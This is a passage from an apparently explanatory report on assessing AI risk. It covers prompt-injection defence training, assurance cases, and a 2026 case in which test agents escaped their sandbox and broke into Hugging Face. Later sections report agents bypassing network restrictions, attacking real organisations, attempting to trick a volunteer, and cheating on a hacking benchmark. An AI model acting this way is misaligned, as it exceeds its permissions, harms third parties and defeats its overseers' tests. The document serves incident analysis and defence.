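measured rate = (share of successes recognised × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)).

Suppose the true attack success rate is 2%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures. The measured rate is then 6.7%, and most of the reported successes are false alarms, because failures far outnumber successes. The housing office's tester largely avoids this problem by searching the outgoing mail for the invented address.

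### A larger set of attacks and a weaker defence

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that the number of attacks used to train a model, which suppliers like to report, can mislead. They ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

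The team then trained one copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it for completing the user's task without obeying the planted instruction. They attacked both copies with three methods not used in training, two of which rewrote the attack up to about 250 times per task. The most successful of the three methods hijacked the copy trained on 7,132 attacks in 19 of 40 AgentDojo tasks, and the copy trained on 4,282 attacks in 11 of the 40.

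They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model imitates recorded examples of correct behaviour. The table shows how many of 40 tasks were hijacked. The last column is for PIPETTE, the team's own attack tool.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, by reward | 11 | 19 | 8 |
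| Llama-3.1-8B, by reward | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B, by imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, by imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

He and colleagues think the older tools reused a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools earn rewards for variety, but the rewards measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's makers had already noticed that it could earn them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE sorts attacks by technique and gives an extra reward for a working attack that uses a new one. It collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either rival, and produced the strongest defence, so a large collection is not harmful in itself.

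The explanation is plausible but unproven. A language model scored how many techniques each collection covered, and the team did not check its scores against human judgement. They also don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

A test with 40 tasks can show only large differences, since each task counts for 2.5 percentage points. The 95% range for the true hijacking rate is about 33% to 63% for the copy hijacked in 19 tasks and about 16% to 43% for the copy hijacked in 11, so the two ranges overlap.

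Both copies were given the same tasks, which can make the comparison more precise, depending on how many tasks both failed. If one copy failed 11 tasks and the other failed those same 11 plus eight more, the copies differed on eight tasks, all in the same direction. Chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 128 tests. If they failed none of the same tasks, they differed on 30, split 19 to 11, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about once in five tests. Laboratories should therefore publish results for each task. The other three comparisons between the older tools show differences of only one or two tasks and add little evidence.

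The study is good evidence that more attacks do not guarantee a better defence, but only weak evidence that they make it worse. The percentages also don't apply to ordinary use, because the team chose tasks where simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, rightly describes the result as a stress test on known weak spots.

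The same caution applies to the tester's 300 emails. If they use only twelve techniques, the 1% limit holds for new wordings of those twelve but gives little assurance about other techniques. She should report the number of techniques as well as the number of emails.

### Likelihood, harm and the risk without the assistant

Risk depends on how likely a loss is and how bad it would be, and averages can hide both. Suppose 150 of the office's 6,000 files record violence at home. A file leaked by accident would have only a 2.5% chance of being one of them, but Ms Okafor's former partner would ask for hers specifically. The office should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of loss. It might accept a wrong date in one reply in a thousand, but not accept any way for the model to send an address to a stranger on its own.

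The office also needs to know what the risk would be without the assistant. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a framework for this comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were concerned with the misuse of models with public weights, and asked how much such a model adds to dangers that already exist, which they call marginal risk. Their framework has six steps:

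1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the existing risk without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of how much risk the model adds.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Before the housing office bought its assistant, caseworkers sometimes sent letters to the wrong person, and a stranger could try to trick them by telephone. Suppose the office recorded ten misdirected replies in its last year without the assistant and four in a trial year with it. The assistant may have reduced accidents, though with such small numbers the difference could be due to chance. It seems more vulnerable to attacks than a caseworker, who would probably become suspicious after receiving the same strange request twenty times, because it starts afresh with each email. The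 marginal risk could therefore be negative for accidents and positive for attacks, which a single total would hide.

The framework prevents people from blaming a model for dangers that existed before it. It is less suited to deciding what risk is acceptable, because the situation before the model may already have been bad. If each new product is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last, the total risk can also grow large without anyone having approved it.

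### An assurance case for the housing office

An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to a claim about a system, and a safety case is an assurance case which claims that the system is safe. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ties a safety case to a particular context of training or use. A safety case for the housing assistant would therefore name the model version, the tools and the settings, and the firm would have to review the case whenever one of them changed.

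Suppose the main claim is that a stranger cannot use the assistant to obtain an applicant's file. The table sets out an invented case.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The case tool opens only the file that matches the sender's address | A programmer read the code, and the wrapper refused 500 handwritten requests for other files | An update or a new tool that skips the check |
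| Replies go only to the address in that file | The mail server's log for every test | A caseworker who changes the address at an attacker's request |
| The model rarely requests a forbidden file | Nine such requests in 300 attacks, all of which the wrapper refused | A new technique or a new model |
| Caseworkers stop wrong drafts | They stopped 24 of 60 planted drafts | The evidence itself, since 36 got through |

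Writing the case out shows which evidence matters. The 300 emails alone would still be consistent with a leak rate of almost 1%. The first two claims justify more confidence because ordinary code enforces them. As long as that code stays in place, the model's 3% failure rate matters less.

The last claim fails, so the main claim is unsupported wherever the office relies on a caseworker's approval. The firm could require a second person to approve any file that goes to a new address, or narrow the main claim to replies that the assistant sends by itself. The main claim also doesn't cover Ms Okafor's former partner, who reads the correct mailbox and so doesn't need to trick anyone. The office needs a separate claim that it has a safe way to contact her.

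An assurance case can become a defence of a decision already made. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, in which 14 people died, found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the plane was safe anyway. Somebody outside the firm should therefore have the job of attacking the argument, and the firm should record any objections it could not answer.

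### Who decides, and what independent auditors could add

The tester can report that the model requested a forbidden file in 3% of attacks, and the lawyer can explain what the law means by an "appropriate" level of security, but neither should accept the remaining risk on behalf of the applicants. For a high-risk system, the AI Act leaves the first judgement of whether the remaining risk is acceptable to the provider, which also profits from the sale. Authorities and courts can overrule that judgement.

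The housing office decides for its own files under data protection law. If that law requires it to assess the effects on applicants, it must seek their views or those of their representatives where appropriate, and consult the data protection authority if the remaining risk is high. These requirements are sensible because applicants bear most of the danger, while the office saves the time. The manager should write down the limits before seeing the test results, since it is tempting to accept whatever figure the tests produce, such as 3%.

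Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). With enough access, an auditor could check what a published attack success rate leaves out, such as how many attempts the testers made, how many techniques the attacks covered and whether the developer dropped unfavourable runs. Auditors could also make results comparable by using the same tests for every developer.

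An annual audit can quickly go out of date. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September. An auditor paid by the developer also has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Even a thorough audit of the developer would not cover the software firm's wrapper or the way caseworkers change an address. Councils that use the same assistant could share the cost of an independent tester, who would repeat a sample of the firm's tests and add attacks the firm has not seen.

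## A case from 2026: test models that broke into other organisations' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents with reduced safeguards when the agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. They were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software.

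An assessor studying the case can ask much the same questions as at the housing office: what the models could do, who noticed that something was wrong, who could have stopped the test and what the law required. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report in August, so she should compare it with what others recorded.

### The decisions in order

The table combines the technical report from OpenAI with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

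| Date | What happened | What staff decided |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report gives no decision to stop |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and withdrew the agents' passwords |
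| 7 July | OpenAI had made repairs | Hacking tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the public internet | None, because OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed it without knowing which model was responsible | It had already told law enforcement |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to evidence that matched Hugging Face's | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |
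| 21 July | OpenAI confirmed publicly that its models were responsible | It promised a full review |

The two companies' records agree on the dates of the intrusion. Hugging Face described an attack over a weekend, and 11 and 12 July were a Saturday and a Sunday. Outside accounts differ slightly on the date of the escape. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a note for the law firm Ballard Spahr, puts it on 9 July, one day later than OpenAI's report does.

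The starting point matters more than that one day. When OpenAI (2026) confirmed the incident on 21 July, it called its findings preliminary and did not mention the alerts of May and June, so the law firm's note of 3 August begins in early July. A reader of these early accounts would think the escape came without warning, but OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble six weeks before.

The decision of 27 June is understandable. A test of hacking ability produces suspicious traffic by design, so once responders had traced the alert to ExploitGym, they had an innocent explanation for it. But they could have explained an attack on something outside the test in the same way. In STPA, the method used earlier for the housing office, the decision counts as a failure to give a command when it was needed.

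Staff acted much more firmly on 5 July. They closed the weakness they had found and reported it to the software's maker the next day. The tests then resumed, and within about a day agents found another way out. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' message exchange or understand its significance, although one of its teams had seen it in May.

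### Filters that stopped the investigators

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Its staff first sent the logs to commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

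As with requests for phishing emails, it was impossible to tell from the text alone whether an attacker or a victim had sent it. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. Running a model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from reaching another company.

OpenAI later let Hugging Face join a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models. Such a programme helps most if defenders join before an attack. The software firm behind the housing assistant should also arrange access in advance, because its logs would contain applicants' letters as well as an attacker's commands.

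### What three narrower assessments would have found

A test of the model alone would have shown that these models were very good at hacking, which is what ExploitGym is meant to measure. But the score could have misled a tester, because an agent can find the answers online without solving the problem. Reading the transcripts would have helped a tester notice this. When OpenAI searched its records after the incident, it found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind these models and had sometimes earned them a reward.

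OpenAI also wrote a new test to measure how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and wrapper. This strongly supports the view that safety depends on the whole product. It also means that a model-only test could have given an alarming or a reassuring result, depending on its set-up, and neither would have shown that staff had let the test continue after an alert.

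A reviewer who examined only the procedures would have found the alert, the advice not to stop and the team whose observations did not reach the right leaders. But much of the record looks like good practice, since the monitoring tool worked, responders found the source, and in July they preserved evidence and told the vendor. The reviewer could not have seen that two days of repairs were too little without knowing how quickly these models could find a new weakness.

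A lawyer who reviewed the plan before the test would have read that OpenAI was testing its own models on its own machines, cut off from the internet. On those facts, no outsider had to give permission. The lawyer would have found the gap only by asking an engineer what would happen if the isolation failed. Afterwards, a lawyer could list the possible claims, but could not judge how strong they were without knowing which model did what and what staff knew at the time.

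An assessor who combined the three would have asked for a rule that stops the test if an agent makes any unapproved connection. Before the test could restart, someone would have to try to break out of the repaired environment with the same model, and a named person outside the testing team would have to approve the restart. This rule would have slowed OpenAI's research but given the on-call staff a clear instruction on 27 June.

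### Does the research exemption cover a model under test?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The European Commission now has to decide whether the Act applies to an internal test that reached another organisation's servers.

OpenAI has a good argument that the Act exempts the model that did most of the damage, because it was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research before they reach the market. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but that exception does not fit well here, because the Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI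 had planned a closed test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have made the broader claim that the exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach.

The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, because the test may have run after that model reached the EU market. The law firm Lewis Silkin, writing about the incident, described the model as recently released. An assessor would therefore need its release date and logs that show which model took each action.

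Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that may stem from a model's development. If all internal testing were exempt, that duty would lose much of its effect. OpenAI could argue that "development" refers to further work on models already on sale. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the people who spoke to Bloomberg about the Commission's plans thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

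*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the exemption protects researchers less than they may assume, because they often publish their models and code alongside their papers. This supports reading the exemption narrowly once a model is public, but does not settle whether it covers a prototype that the company never deliberately released.

The Act probably covers the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, if that model was on the market, but it seems unclear whether the Act also covers the tests of the prototype. The Commission might not have to settle the question about the prototype, since agents running on each model took part in the intrusion.

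The Commission could enforce these duties only from 2 August 2026, after the intrusion had ended, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for what happened in July. The Commission could reply that poor risk assessment continued after that date. To show this, it would need evidence of how OpenAI ran its later tests.

### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission had sent its first requests for information by early September but had not named the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin. The AI Office is asking, among other things,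 whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

Stanciuc reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. If it finds that a company violated the Act, it can fine the company up to 3% of its annual sales.

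Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers is punishable in itself. A misleading account of what happened on 27 June could therefore lead to a fine even if the research exemption applied.

### Who is liable when nobody intended the intrusion

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face in the course of their work, the company would be liable. The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, points out that the law treats an AI agent very differently. An agent has no legal responsibility of its own, so a claimant has to find fault in something people did.

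Cohen and colleagues make the case for liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage. A prosecutor could call it reckless to disable a highly capable model's safeguards, ask it to exploit software and leave it with even a restricted connection to the outside. Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university and government computers without further direction from him.

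But for this offence, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI built an environment meant to keep its agents in. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Amazon case, OpenAI might count as the one that accessed Hugging Face, because it gave the agents their task, but that would not make the access intentional. The customer in that case wanted the agent to visit Amazon's website, whereas nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agents to visit Hugging Face.

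Ryan Calo, another law professor, told AFP in a report carried by eNCA that a criminal case would be unlikely to succeed. In his view, the people responsible would have to be substantially certain that the crime would happen and go ahead anyway. The alerts show that OpenAI had reason to worry, but hardly that it was certain. The result is similar under British law. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) finds no sign of the intent that the Computer Misuse Act requires, and identifies a possible gap in the law where somebody releases a dangerous system through negligence or recklessness. The EU's directive on attacks against information systems also concerns intentional acts.

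A civil claim for negligence looks more promising, because it depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Both sides could use the technical report. A claimant could argue that after three warnings an escape was foreseeable. OpenAI could reply that it repaired the known weakness before it resumed testing, and that even the software's maker did not know about the next one. The claimant would probably have the stronger argument, since the repeated escapes were themselves a warning that another weakness might exist. Cohen and colleagues, who wrote before the report appeared, suggest that companies record the risk assessment, the containment and the names of those who approved a test with reduced safeguards, as a defence against a charge of recklessness.

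Claimants may not need to explain how the model reached its decisions. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, compares the problem to a self-driving car running a red light, where a court may infer fault from the event itself. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), she says the developer is often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but firms that host or deploy a model may share it if their choices contributed to the harm. The software firm behind the housing assistant could share responsibility if it gave a model more access than the work required.

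In the weeks after the incident, Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would not sue at that time, and he asked for changes in the law. More than a dozen US state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, and Alabama's subpoenaed it in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Law firms cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say no court has yet decided how to judge intent when a program carries out the intrusion.

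The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Under such a rule, Hugging Face would not have to argue about intent, and the company that chose how to contain the test would bear the cost. The rule could also discourage developers from looking for incidents that nobody else has noticed. Such a law should therefore treat developers that report incidents promptly better than those that keep quiet.

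### Two other disclosures

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking tests. The review began on 23 July, and the company stopped all its hacking tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, the earliest in April, in which its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

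The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The models therefore did not have to escape, and for much of the time they treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic considers what happened closer to an operational failure than to a model failure. That is fair for the open connection, but less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote in its reasoning in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued the attack.

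The same mistake could happen at the housing office. A tester may have a written promise that the copy of the assistant cannot send real email, but the copy may still be connected to the live mail server. Before she starts, she should try to send a message from the copy to her own address.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access so its tests would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code, which he refused. AISI ended the runs within an hour of its security alert on 28 July and found no resulting real-world harm.

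| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents found a way out | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Safeguards removed | Filters, usual system prompt, automatic review | Filters and monitoring | Developers' filters against hacking |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later review | AISI's security team |
| Effect on outsiders | Code run on 41 servers, four private code collections copied | Access to three organisations' systems | Attempts at deception, mostly unsuccessful |

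The unauthorised actions at AISI took place between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI had confirmed its own incident. The institute says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider that decision soon enough. It now requires a specific justification for such access. The general security system detected only unusual traffic leaving the network. Monitoring designed for the test could have blocked the actions as they happened.

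### Limits of tests with reduced safeguards

These incidents show that current models can carry out sustained attacks on real organisations without anyone directing each step. They do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the models were given hacking tasks and lacked filters that customers' versions have. AISI warns that it cannot say how likely the behaviour is in other settings, or when its agents' reasoning treated the targets as real.

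The counts are also poor evidence of differences between models. In AISI's test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, but the runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Anthropic saw its newest model stop once it recognised a real target, while an older one continued. Anthropic rightly urges caution about this difference, because these were three separate incidents with different tasks, not a controlled comparison.

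OpenAI's hundredfold reduction could still leave many attacks a day in a widely used product. If a model attacked its surroundings in one of every 20 runs without protections, it would do so in one of every 2,000 with the usual protections. The figure also comes from a hacking test, so it does not give the rate of attacks when a model answers housing enquiries, which might be far lower.

Such behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests. In May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that required files the agent could not open, and it tried to bypass its network restrictions to reach them. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards forbidden methods, although some of its agents used such methods even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

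The housing office's tester can check for this without switching off any safeguards. She gives the assistant 20 requests it cannot complete within its rules, such as writing a reply that depends on a file the case tool blocks. Then she reads the assistant's tool requests to see whether it passes the matter to a caseworker or keeps trying other ways to get the file.
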